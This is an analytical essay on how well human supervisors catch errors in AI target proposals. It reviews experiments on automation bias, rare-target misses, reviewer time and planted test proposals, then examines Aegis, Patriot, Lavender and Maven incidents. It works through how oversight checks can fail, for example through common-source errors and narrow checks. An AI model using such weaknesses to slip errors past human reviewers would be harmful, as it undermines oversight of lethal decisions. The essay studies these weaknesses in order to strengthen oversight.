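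The evidence for the difference in automation bias is stronger. The difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI, age and sex. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. Other explanations are possible. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took part three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets participated, for a small amount of course credit. Cadets who expect to command soldiers may also have looked more carefully at the aircraft than members of an online panel did.

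Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but whether the adviser was human or artificial made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets did respond to the right kind of information, but they trusted a false description, since the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one.

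### Detectors that favour one side

A machine can also influence how a person identifies a target without proposing an identification itself. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers searched a virtual landscape for human figures, by day and by night, and identified each as hostile or friendly. In some conditions an automatic detector highlighted figures for them. It did not label the figures hostile or friendly, but the researchers had set it to detect hostile figures more readily than friendly ones, or the reverse, or both equally.

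The highlighting helped soldiers find more figures, especially at night. They were also better at telling friend from foe among highlighted figures than among the rest. Perhaps they had more time to examine the highlighted figures because they didn't have to search for them.

The detector's leaning also changed how much evidence they demanded before calling a figure hostile. To some extent it should have. Suppose that half the figures in an area are hostile, and that a detector highlights 90 per cent of the hostile ones and 30 per cent of the friendly ones. Three out of four highlighted figures are then hostile. Signal detection theory expresses the criterion as a ratio, β, which is how many times likelier the evidence must be if the figure is hostile than if it is friendly before the observer answers "hostile". If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best value is

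β = P(friendly) / P(hostile).

β is 1 for an unhighlighted scene with equal numbers on each side. For a highlighted figure in this example, it is 0.25/0.75, or one-third, so the observer should answer "hostile" unless the visual evidence favours the other answer by more than three to one.

The soldiers adjusted β in the right direction but not far enough, a common pattern that psychologists call "sluggish beta". In the example, they might have lowered β only to two-thirds instead of to one-third. They made too little use of the information in the highlighting, which is closer to aversion than to automation bias. In the field this sluggishness may offer some protection, because a detector's leaning in a new theatre may differ from the one its developers measured. The best β for targeting is also higher than this formula gives, because shooting a friend is usually worse than missing an enemy.

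Labels may also have no measurable effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which people decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without a commercial system that detects, tracks and labels what is on the screen. In simple scenes, where people felt sure of what they saw, the labels made no significant difference. The same team, writing for the Australian Army Research Centre, questions the usual assumption that people always give a tool's output some weight.

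That is a fair warning, but there may still be a small effect even when a difference is not statistically significant. Labels of this kind also name a broad category, such as "person" or "vehicle". Someone who can plainly see a person learns nothing from the label "person", so there was little advice to follow.

### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, asked people whether to attack, whereas the experiments so far asked them what an object was. It used a replica of a decision-support system for targeting and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Its abstract, reprinted by the security technologist Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", above all when a strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians.

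*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same study, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The difference disappeared when they were given more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no sign of automation bias, and complains that lawyers and ethicists so often accuse supervisors of rubber-stamping machines' proposals that the claim risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

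The complaint has some merit, because no other experiment comes as close to the real task, with serving personnel, a realistic screen and a decision about force. But the finding only compares two sources, and a supervisor can trust a machine less than a human and still trust it too much. Suppose 60 per cent of the proposals from each source deserve approval, and people approve 90 per cent of the analysts' proposals and 80 per cent of the software's. They show more aversion to the software than to the analysts, yet they approve at least half of the software's bad proposals, even if they approve every good one.

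To test whether supervisors can tell a machine's good proposals from its bad ones, a study has to include proposals that the researchers know to be wrong and count how many are approved. A lower approval rate for the machine's proposals than for those from another source shows only that people applied a stricter criterion to the machine, since they could be rejecting more of its good and bad proposals alike. Survey respondents also aren't under pressure from a commander waiting for the next target. Shereshevsky, who calls for caution because this is a single study, would presumably accept most of these points.

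Surveys of attitudes provide less direct evidence. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. It was a conjoint survey, which varies several features of a described system at once to find out which of them matter. Officers trusted AI more if its purpose was not lethal, if it was precise, if people kept some control over it, and if there was international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts the view that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But nobody in the survey was given advice to accept or reject.

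More of the West Point cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing. But in the statistical model, people's attitudes to AI did not predict whether they would follow its wrong advice.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each experiment let people see. When two judges disagree on a two-way question, and their mistakes are independent, the odds that the first is right are

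[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)],

where p is how often the first judge is right in such cases and q how often the second is. Take a program that is right 80 per cent of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. A supervisor with a sharp image who is right 95 per cent of the time has odds of 19 to 1. In a disagreement the supervisor is then nearly five times as likely to be right as the program. With a blurred image and 60 per cent accuracy, the supervisor's odds are 1.5 to 1, and the program is nearly three times as likely to be right. The same person should overrule the program in the first case and, if only accuracy counts, give way in the second.

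People behave roughly as the formula predicts. They deferred to the advice most in the robot experiments, where they had only a fading memory to compare with it. They deferred less when identifying aircraft they could check against a guide, and less still if they had done well during practice. In the Australian simulations, where they trusted their own eyes, the labels had no measurable effect. A supervisor is therefore most exposed to a machine's errors when the image is worst, which is also when the machine is likely to be less accurate. The formula also assumes that the supervisor and the machine make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same bad report, they will not disagree.

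The weak point is the supervisor's estimate of q, the machine's accuracy. Supervisors can judge their own accuracy from how clear the picture looks, but they have to judge the machine's from a description, from how it behaves or from experience. The participants in the robot experiments badly misjudged it, and the cadets accepted a claim about testing. Experience can also mislead. In a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

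Higher stakes, by contrast, make people more reluctant to accept a machine's proposal. Participants who had first seen civilians were slower to change their minds, and Israeli personnel were most sceptical of the machine when a strike would harm many bystanders. This reluctance may save lives, but it is little evidence that people can pick out the wrong proposals, since it also makes them slower to approve the right ones.

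The experiments also differed in when people saw the machine's advice. In the robot and aircraft experiments, people gave an answer before the advice arrived. The soldiers with the detector and the Australian participants saw the machine's marks while looking at the scene, as a supervisor sees the yellow boxes on a Maven display. People who see the advice before answering may never form a view of their own, so an experimenter can't observe a change of mind and has to compare their accuracy with that of people who received no advice.

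### Judging first, stating reliability and giving reasons

The most obvious remedy is to ask for the supervisor's own answer before showing the machine's. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing because they make people reason before they can rely on a suggestion. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. For decisions about force, Holbrook and colleagues propose that the system could hold back its recommendation until the person has had time to think, or show it only on request.

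Experiments with a robot adviser suggest that having supervisors answer before they see the machine's proposal will not be enough to protect their judgement. Every participant gave an answer and a confidence rating before hearing from the robot, and most still reversed when it disagreed. Neither these experiments nor Horowitz and Kahn's compared people who answered first with people who saw the advice first, so they don't show how much answering first helps in identifying targets, though it may have reduced the robot's influence.

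Whether or not giving a first answer affects the supervisor's judgement, it records what the supervisor saw without help. If that answer conflicts with the machine's, a commander can require a closer look or a second source before anyone gives way. The confidence rating is also useful, because people who were more confident kept their first answer more often. On a busy display, however, a supervisor can judge an object independently only if the software first shows it without a label, preferably among objects it has not proposed. This takes up some of the time that armies buy the software to save.

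A second remedy is to tell supervisors how reliable the machine is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009) with a simulated device that queries a target electronically, much as the F-15 pilots did over Iraq. If the device receives no friendly reply, it reports "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a bystander or a friend with a broken transponder. The researchers varied the reliability of this answer during the experiment and told half of the 24 participants what it was. Those participants matched their readiness to shoot to the device's actual reliability more closely than those who had to work it out.

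The researchers likewise suggest telling soldiers with the biased detector which way it is biased. This could help with sluggish beta, because a soldier who knows that three out of four highlighted figures are hostile can use that proportion when judging each one.

A reliability figure must be true, however, and must apply to the case at hand. The cadets' response to the words "extensive testing" shows how readily people act on such a statement without evidence for it. A correct average can also mislead. A program that is right 90 per cent of the time overall may be right 98 per cent of the time about tanks in open country and 60 per cent of the time about vehicles parked between houses. A supervisor who sees only the average will trust the program too much among houses and slightly too little in open country. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who distrusted AI in general paid less attention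 to how well tested the particular system was.

Explanations, the third remedy, have the most ambiguous evidence. In *Black Box Warfare*, they reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. A reader's notes beneath Schneier's post describe the explanation as three items of source data shown with each strike. Such details let a supervisor notice that a source is old or doesn't support the conclusion, but they also make a proposal look better founded even when it isn't.

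The explanations raised approval of the machine's proposals to the level of approval of the analysts'. That is an improvement if the proposals were good, but the explanations may also have increased approval of any bad ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best in that review got people to verify the output independently. An explanation for a proposed target should therefore point the supervisor to something checkable, such as the road wheels that distinguish one vehicle from another or the time at which a phone was last located. To learn whether such explanations work, testers would have to attach equally plausible ones to wrong proposals and count how many of those proposals supervisors approve.

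## How many wrong proposals a second look can remove

Suppose a program makes 900 correct proposals and 100 wrong ones. A supervisor does as well as the mushroom picker did at first, approving 90 per cent of the correct ones and refusing 70 per cent of the wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1.8. The numbers are invented, but this d′ lies between the 0.6 of students matching strangers in drone stills and the 3.4 of operators looking for missile launchers in radar images. The supervisor approves 810 correct proposals and 30 wrong ones. The check therefore reduces the share of wrong targets from 10 per cent to 3.6 per cent, but it also removes 90 valid targets.

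The general rule is simplest in odds. If b is the base rate, H the share of correct proposals that the supervisor approves, and F the share of wrong ones, then

odds that an approved target is wrong = b/(1 − b) × F/H.

Here the odds start at 1 to 9. Since F/H is 0.3/0.9, the check cuts them to a third, or 1 to 27.

A second supervisor is equally able to tell correct proposals from wrong ones (d′ is still 1.8) but is readier to approve, and passes 98 per cent of the correct ones. About 60 of the wrong ones also get through, so 6.4 per cent of approved targets are wrong, but this supervisor refuses only 18 valid targets. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the second supervisor makes 78 mistakes, compared with 120 for the first and 100 for someone who approves everything. A unit that scored its supervisors on overall accuracy would therefore prefer the second, and would score better with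 no check at all than with the first. The first supervisor is a better choice than the second only if a wrong strike is at least 2.4 times as bad as a missed target.

A supervisor who cannot tell correct identifications from wrong ones leaves 10 per cent of approved targets wrong, however many proposals they refuse. Refusing half of the proposals at random would halve the number of wrong strikes, but only by halving the total number of strikes.

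### Common-source errors

So far we have assumed that the supervisor has a fair chance of noticing each error. Suppose instead that half of the wrong proposals are common-source errors, in which the program and the supervisor rely on the same false report. The supervisor approves 45 of these 50, the same share as for correct proposals, and 15 of the other 50, the same rate as before. In total, 60 of the 870 approved targets are wrong, or 6.9 per cent.

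Checking more closely does little to reduce these errors, because they come from the file. A supervisor who caught all the other errors would still leave 5.3 per cent of approved targets wrong. If all 100 errors were of this kind, the check would achieve nothing except the loss of 90 valid targets.

Judgements can also become less independent because people influence one another. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) presents a mathematical model that includes a term for the correlation between human and machine errors. The paper cites research by Lorenz and colleagues in which social influence made people's estimates more alike and could make the group less accurate.

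### Why a better machine's errors are harder to catch

Suppose engineers improve the program until only 10 of its 1,000 proposals are wrong. If the first supervisor still catches wrong proposals and refuses valid ones at the same rates, only 3 of the 894 approved targets are wrong. But the supervisor now refuses about 14 valid targets for every wrong one caught.

A supervisor who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would approve proposals much more readily. With a d′ of 1.8, the policy that minimises mistakes lets through 62 per cent of wrong proposals when one in ten is wrong, and 95 per cent when one in a hundred is. Even a supervisor who considers a wrong strike ten times as bad as a missed target should refuse only about 36 per cent of wrong proposals when one in a hundred is wrong. A supervisor who catches few wrong proposals may therefore be neither lazy nor biased, because approving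 nearly everything can be sensible when the supervisor has a limited ability to discriminate and the machine is very accurate.

The errors that survive an improvement may also be the difficult ones. Suppose 60 of the original 100 errors were easy, such as buses labelled as tanks, and the supervisor refused 90 per cent of them. The other 40 were close lookalikes, and the supervisor refused 40 per cent of those, which gives the 70 refusals in the example. If engineers then remove the easy errors, the supervisor catches only 16 of the remaining 40. The share of wrong identifications on the approved list still falls from 3.6 to 2.7 per cent, but the engineers deserve nearly all the credit.

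People may also look less carefully at the output of a machine that is usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable. Even with the less reliable system, they detected fewer than people who did the task by hand.

### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have studied a similar problem for two decades, mostly with airport and cancer screening in mind. In their experiments, people search for a rare target, such as a knife in a bag, and sometimes miss it. A supervisor is looking for rare wrong proposals, so a miss corresponds to approving one.

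In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images for targets. People missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the same effect with letters, mammograms, road hazards and moving displays. Radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible.

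Misses can become much more common at still lower rates. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players screened baggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection fell with the logarithm of frequency. Sawyer and Hancock found a similar curve for malicious emails, according to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). Each item in the game had its own frequency, and the errors a supervisor needs to catch may also differ in frequency. For example, one proposal in 20 may be wrong, while only one in 2,000 is an ambulance.

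*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the best summary, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. In the worked example, the second supervisor differs from the first in this way. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

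It is unclear whether the effect carries over to supervisors. A supervisor looking inside a box on the screen is classifying an object, not searching for one, and in classification tasks the result depends on feedback. When one category becomes rare and nobody tells people whether they were right, they tend to widen that category to include doubtful cases. Papesh and colleagues, whom Caruso and co-authors cite, asked people to match unfamiliar faces, which is close to what a supervisor does when confirming who someone is. People missed mismatches more often when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback on their answers.

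Supervisors seldom learn which of their approvals were wrong, and this evidence suggests that might protect them from the drift. But they can form the same expectation in other ways, such as being told in a briefing that the program is 99 per cent accurate. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* states that expectations from instructions and from experience affect search differently, and that their combined effect under stress is underexplored.

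Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that raised the detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. This also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other failures. Showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not help, nor did splitting the image into two halves shown one after the other. Recording people on video made them better overall but did not narrow the gap between their performance on rare and common targets.

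Taylor and colleagues did eliminate the effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not they thought a target was present. When other researchers then also asked whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back. A supervisor could still use the first step by naming the harmless object that a proposed target most resembles before deciding whether it is a target.

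The nearest military tests used cameras and alarms instead of target proposals. In a study supported by the US Army Research Laboratory, people watched simulated video from several surveillance cameras and missed about 45 per cent of threats when only two appeared in two hours (FMLink, *Carnegie Mellon*, 2013). *Characterizing Human Performance*, by Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, describes a stricter test for guards at protected sites. People classify 1,000 alarms as nuisances or attacks. The last alarm is always an attack, and for some participants it is the first they have seen. An army could test a targeting team the same way by making the thousandth proposal a wrong one, such as a school bus.

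### Vigilance and the time for each proposal

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review about aviation, cites decades of research in which people became worse at picking out infrequent signals the longer they watched for them. Several studies concluded that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours. Lapses in attention may also explain much of the rare-target effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched, and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

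How long a supervisor can spend on a proposal is a matter of arithmetic. If R reviewers each work H hours, N proposals arrive, and k reviewers look at each one, the time available is

t = 60RH / (kN) minutes.

Ten reviewers working eight hours on the 1,000 proposals have 4.8 minutes for each. If there were twice as many proposals, or if two reviewers checked each one, a reviewer would have 2.4 minutes per proposal. In the formula, reviewers and hours are interchangeable, but five people working sixteen hours will get less done than ten people working eight. The result is also only an average. If half of the proposals arrive in one hour, the reviewers will have to hurry or let a queue build up while the targets move.

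Suppose haste lowers d′ from 1.8 to 1 and the supervisor still approves 90 per cent of correct proposals. About 61 wrong ones then go through, and 7 per cent of approved targets are wrong. The size of this drop in d′ is a guess, and the actual drop will depend on what the check involves. Someone comparing two clear photographs may need a few seconds, while someone tracing a phone's last known position through a file may need half an hour. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that time limits changed the effect of rarity. This does not show that haste is harmless, because they were studying rarity, not haste, and experimenters tend to set tight deadlines for easier images.

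The rule for proposals that nobody has time to check can matter more than the quality of the checks. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, the ten reviewers can complete 480 in a day. If the other 520 proposals go through unchecked, 7.2 per cent of all approved targets are wrong, even though every check was as good as the first supervisor's. If unchecked proposals lapse instead, the figure stays at 3.6 per cent, but more than 500 valid targets escape attack. A commander under pressure will notice these missed targets at once, but may never learn of the additional wrong targets approved when unchecked proposals go through.

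### People and machines together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people and AI working together with each working alone, across 106 experiments. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's output, as a supervisor does.

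The average conceals a difference between tasks. When people were better than the machine, the two together did better than either alone, but when the machine was better, adding people made the results worse than the machine's own. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that Cabrera and others ran with the same design. In two of them the machine was 73 per cent accurate. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the machine. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the machine, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. Armies tend to buy software for tasks at which it beats people, and those are the tasks where adding people made the results worse.

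More recent work has found much the same. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People and machines together again did better than people alone, but fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone. Results were better when person and machine handled different parts of a task. In targeting, for example, the software could find vehicles and a person who knows the district could judge what the vehicles are doing there. The review excluded simple classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about software that labels tanks.

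These comparisons also use a demanding standard, which can be the wrong one for targeting. In the worked example, the program alone is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, and with the first supervisor the outcome is right in 880. Measured by overall accuracy, the supervisor makes the results worse, yet that supervisor removes 70 of the 100 wrong targets. Gaube and colleagues treat detecting errors as a separate and less demanding aim of oversight than outperforming both person and machine. An army has to decide which of these aims it wants a supervisor to meet before it can judge whether the check works.

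People may also do better if they learn from their mistakes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the correct answers. When people received this feedback and the machine explained its advice, human–machine combinations tended to outperform the better of the human or machine alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. No study had compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences may be responsible. In the search experiments, however, feedback after every trial made people miss more rare targets. If 990 of 1,000 proposals are correct, a supervisor who receives accurate feedback mostly learns to approve them.

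### A second source or a second reviewer

The table shows the effect of several remedies on the original 1,000 proposals. Each reviewer has the first supervisor's rates and judges independently of the others. The last column shows the results if half of the errors are common-source errors.

| Arrangement | Wrong proposals approved | Correct proposals refused | Approved targets that are wrong | With common-source errors |
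|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| One supervisor | 30 | 90 | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| One supervisor, second source | 10 | 90 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 9 | 171 | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Two reviewers, either may approve | 51 | 9 | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 22 | 25 | 2.4% | 6.4% |

A second source of equal quality, such as an image from another sensor, raises sensitivity. If the errors in the two sources are unrelated, the combined value is

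d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²),

or about 2.6 here. This is the only arrangement in the table that does much about common-source errors, and it helps only if the second source does not depend on the faulty data. Even then about half of those errors go through, because the supervisor is weighing good evidence against bad evidence that looks just as good.

Two reviewers who must both approve a target remove as many ordinary errors as a second source does, but they refuse nearly twice as many valid targets. They also do little to catch a false report, because both of them read it. A majority of three removes more errors than one supervisor and refuses fewer valid targets, but it requires more than twice as many looks. If the same ten people do them all, the time for each look falls from 4.8 to about 2.2 minutes. If that haste reduced d′ to 1, about 7 per cent of approved targets would be wrong, and one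 unhurried supervisor would do better.

The row in which either reviewer may approve corresponds to a scheme with good experimental results. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated a scheme in which a person and a machine judge each case separately, and a second person is called in only if the two disagree. The simulation used more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancers, deepfakes and news headlines. In every dataset, the scheme beat the usual practice of giving people the machine's advice, and it did so by 4.45 percentage points overall.

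This is less encouraging for targeting. A proposal already counts as the machine's vote in favour, so under this scheme it goes ahead if either person agrees. In the datasets, too, the gain came from accepting more of the machine's correct answers. When the machine was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided against the machine only 47 per cent of the time. People who received the machine's advice directly kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time. Deference cannot explain the 47 per cent, because the second person had not seen the machine's answer. The cases the machine got wrong were evidently hard for people as well. Real reviewers will therefore fall short of the figures in the table, which assume that reviewers make mistakes independently of one another.

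Becker and colleagues report that having two people search reduced the rare-target effect in some screening experiments but not in others. A second reviewer probably helps most by knowing something the first does not. In Ben-Asher and Gonzalez's simulation of computer security work, knowledge of the particular network improved decisions more than general expertise did. By the same reasoning, someone who knows which farms use white trucks may help more than another expert on tanks.

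Giving each reviewer fewer proposals leaves more time and attention for each one. If that brings d′ back up from 1 to 1.8, the share of approved targets that are wrong falls from 7 to 3.6 per cent. The army can reduce the number by hiring more reviewers, which leaves the mix of proposals unchanged, or by having the software withhold its least confident proposals. Withholding them removes many errors before anyone looks, but the errors that remain include those about which the software is most confident, which are rarer and perhaps harder to notice.

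### Planted false proposals

Commanders need to know these rates, and supervisors cannot discover them by introspection. Testers can measure them directly by planting proposals they know to be false. Airports already do something similar with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real bags and immediately notifies the screener when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

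Planted tests can also improve the search itself. Becker and colleagues had students look for a rare letter T among Ls, and scattered extra trials through the task that each contained a T and were followed by feedback. The students then found more of the real Ts, with no increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible letters, the extra trials raised detection from 68 to 76 per cent. The benefit came from believing that targets were more common, not from the feedback alone. But when all the planted trials contained the same letter, people became no better at finding the other. Similarly, a supervisor whose planted tests all show buses may get better at noticing buses but no better at noticing ambulances.

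*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which a second reader checks each case. If planting only makes supervisors more suspicious, they will refuse more valid targets as well as more wrong ones. Bursts of common targets raised false alarms in the same way in Wolfe's experiments. In the worked example, the second supervisor would then perform like the first, who prevents 30 wrong strikes and loses 72 valid targets.

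A fair test therefore has to include proposals that testers know to be correct, preferably surprising ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI's work, warns that scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion. It also recommends adding 0.5 to each count, because someone who catches every planted error would otherwise have an infinite d′. Small tests are imprecise. A supervisor who refuses 14 of 20 planted proposals could have a true refusal rate anywhere between about 48 and 85 per cent. With 140 refusals out of 200, the range is about 63 to 76 per cent. The software must also withdraw each planted proposal as soon as the supervisor answers, so that a mistaken approval cannot lead to a strike.

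With both rates known, a commander can even estimate how often the program is wrong without learning the truth about any real target. The first supervisor refuses 10 per cent of correct proposals and 70 per cent of wrong ones, and refuses 160 of the 1,000 overall. The base rate is then

b = (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 10 per cent.

This method misses common-source errors. If they make up half of the wrong proposals, the supervisor refuses only 130 of the 1,000, and the formula gives a base rate of 5 per cent when the true figure is 10. To detect these errors, testers would have to plant false reports in the files as well as false labels on the images, or investigate a random sample of approved targets using sources that neither the program nor the supervisor had used.

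## What is known about human checks in recent wars

Armed forces have not published figures of this kind for real targets. The public record consists of investigations of a few disasters, accounts by unnamed soldiers and officials, and outside counts of civilian deaths. The oldest and best-documented cases come from air defence, where crews have worked with automatic identification since the 1980s.

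### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

The US Navy's Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot both find and track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles against them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) shows that the two have similar operating modes. The crew can identify each radar track by hand, the software can identify and rank threats for the crew to engage, or the system can fire by itself unless someone stops it.

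In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly. Its data showed a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one. Reading the altitude twice, a few seconds apart, would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. But the ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

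The software on the Vincennes displayed the correct information, but the crew did not take it in. Because they were not approving a machine's proposal, the case provides little evidence about automation bias. It does show that a crew that already expects an attack may not correct its mistake even when the right information is on the display. Several qualified sailors normally take part in identifying an aircraft with Aegis, so more than one person probably missed the mistake.

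In Iraq in 2003, two Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft that the system had misclassified, and three people died. In at least one of these engagements, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the decision to fire. In a third incident that year, a Patriot battery was itself mistaken for an enemy missile site.

It is unclear what that person could have checked. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's comparison, an operator who identifies a track by hand uses its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an automatic friend-or-foe query. The software uses the same four. An operator who rechecked them was therefore likely to reach the same wrong answer, and would have needed something else, such as a flight schedule or a call to another unit, to reach a different one.

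The Army had also given its crews little reason to check the system's identifications. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave little time to respond, and its training relied on rote drills. Patriot had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, and operators had learned to favour "trusting the system without question". In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and technical failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission.

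Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation's doctrine and training can make people more or less likely to trust a machine. The contrast between the US Navy's Aegis crews and the US Army's Patriot crews supports this, but it isn't enough to determine which approach is safer. That would require knowing how often Aegis crews correctly overruled their system and how often Patriot crews correctly trusted theirs.

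### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Investigators of the air-defence cases could at least compare the system's data with the crew's actions. The argument over Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly rates residents of Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, is based almost entirely on testimony.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender proposed. According to Wolf's summary, the operator checked only that the target was male. If the target was a woman, the operator assumed the system had made a mistake, because the military knew of no female operatives. A second program, Where's Daddy?, then alerted operators when the man reached his home, and an attack followed. The article does not say what sensors or data the second program used, so it is unclear how anyone confirmed that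 the person entering the house was the person on the list.

If the account is right, this check was real but very narrow. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 proposals were wrong. If 30 of those 100 named women, checking for sex would remove all 30 without losing any valid targets, but 7.2 per cent of the approved targets would still be wrong, compared with 3.6 per cent for the first supervisor in that example. The check approves every man, so it cannot distinguish a fighter from a civilian among them. If the program learned its traits from male suspects and seldom flagged women, the check would catch even fewer errors.

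Israel denies that Lavender's output alone can justify an attack. Wolf notes that it has also argued that critics should look at the whole targeting process, in which, it says, targets go through the same verification as they would without software. Israel is describing what the rules require, while the officers who spoke to +972 were describing what they did.

In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that a Lavender prediction needed support from human-derived intelligence, and that the requirement fell from two pieces to one at the start of the war. Some researchers read this as contradicting the first account, since looking for corroboration is a more thorough check than confirming the target's sex. Both reports could be true, because the sources may have served in different units or different months, and a hurried unit can skip a step that the rules require. The value of the one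 remaining piece of intelligence also depends on whether it had already been used to calculate the man's score.

Wolf uses the +972 account as an illustration and explicitly does not assume that the military used the systems as reported. This caution is sensible because the 20-second figure is an estimate by unnamed officers, the denial comes from the institution they accuse, and neither side has produced a log of how long a file stayed open or how many names an analyst struck out.

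### Project Maven in Syria and Somalia

The US military has used target-finding software for longer than most accounts of the "first AI war" suggest. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven Smart System, began with computer vision software that picks out objects in drone video. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, traces the software's early use. It draws on *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who dates the software's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017.

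In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was directed at the compound. The Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a farm worker on his way home from an olive press with two friends, lost his right arm, and both friends died. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

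By this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The commander had to judge whether the people in this unexplained vehicle were a threat, with a raid in progress about 300 metres away. Nothing published shows what the commander could see of the men inside or how long the decision took. Without the detection, though, perhaps nobody would have considered attacking the vehicle, so a detector can increase the risk to bystanders even when its labels are correct.

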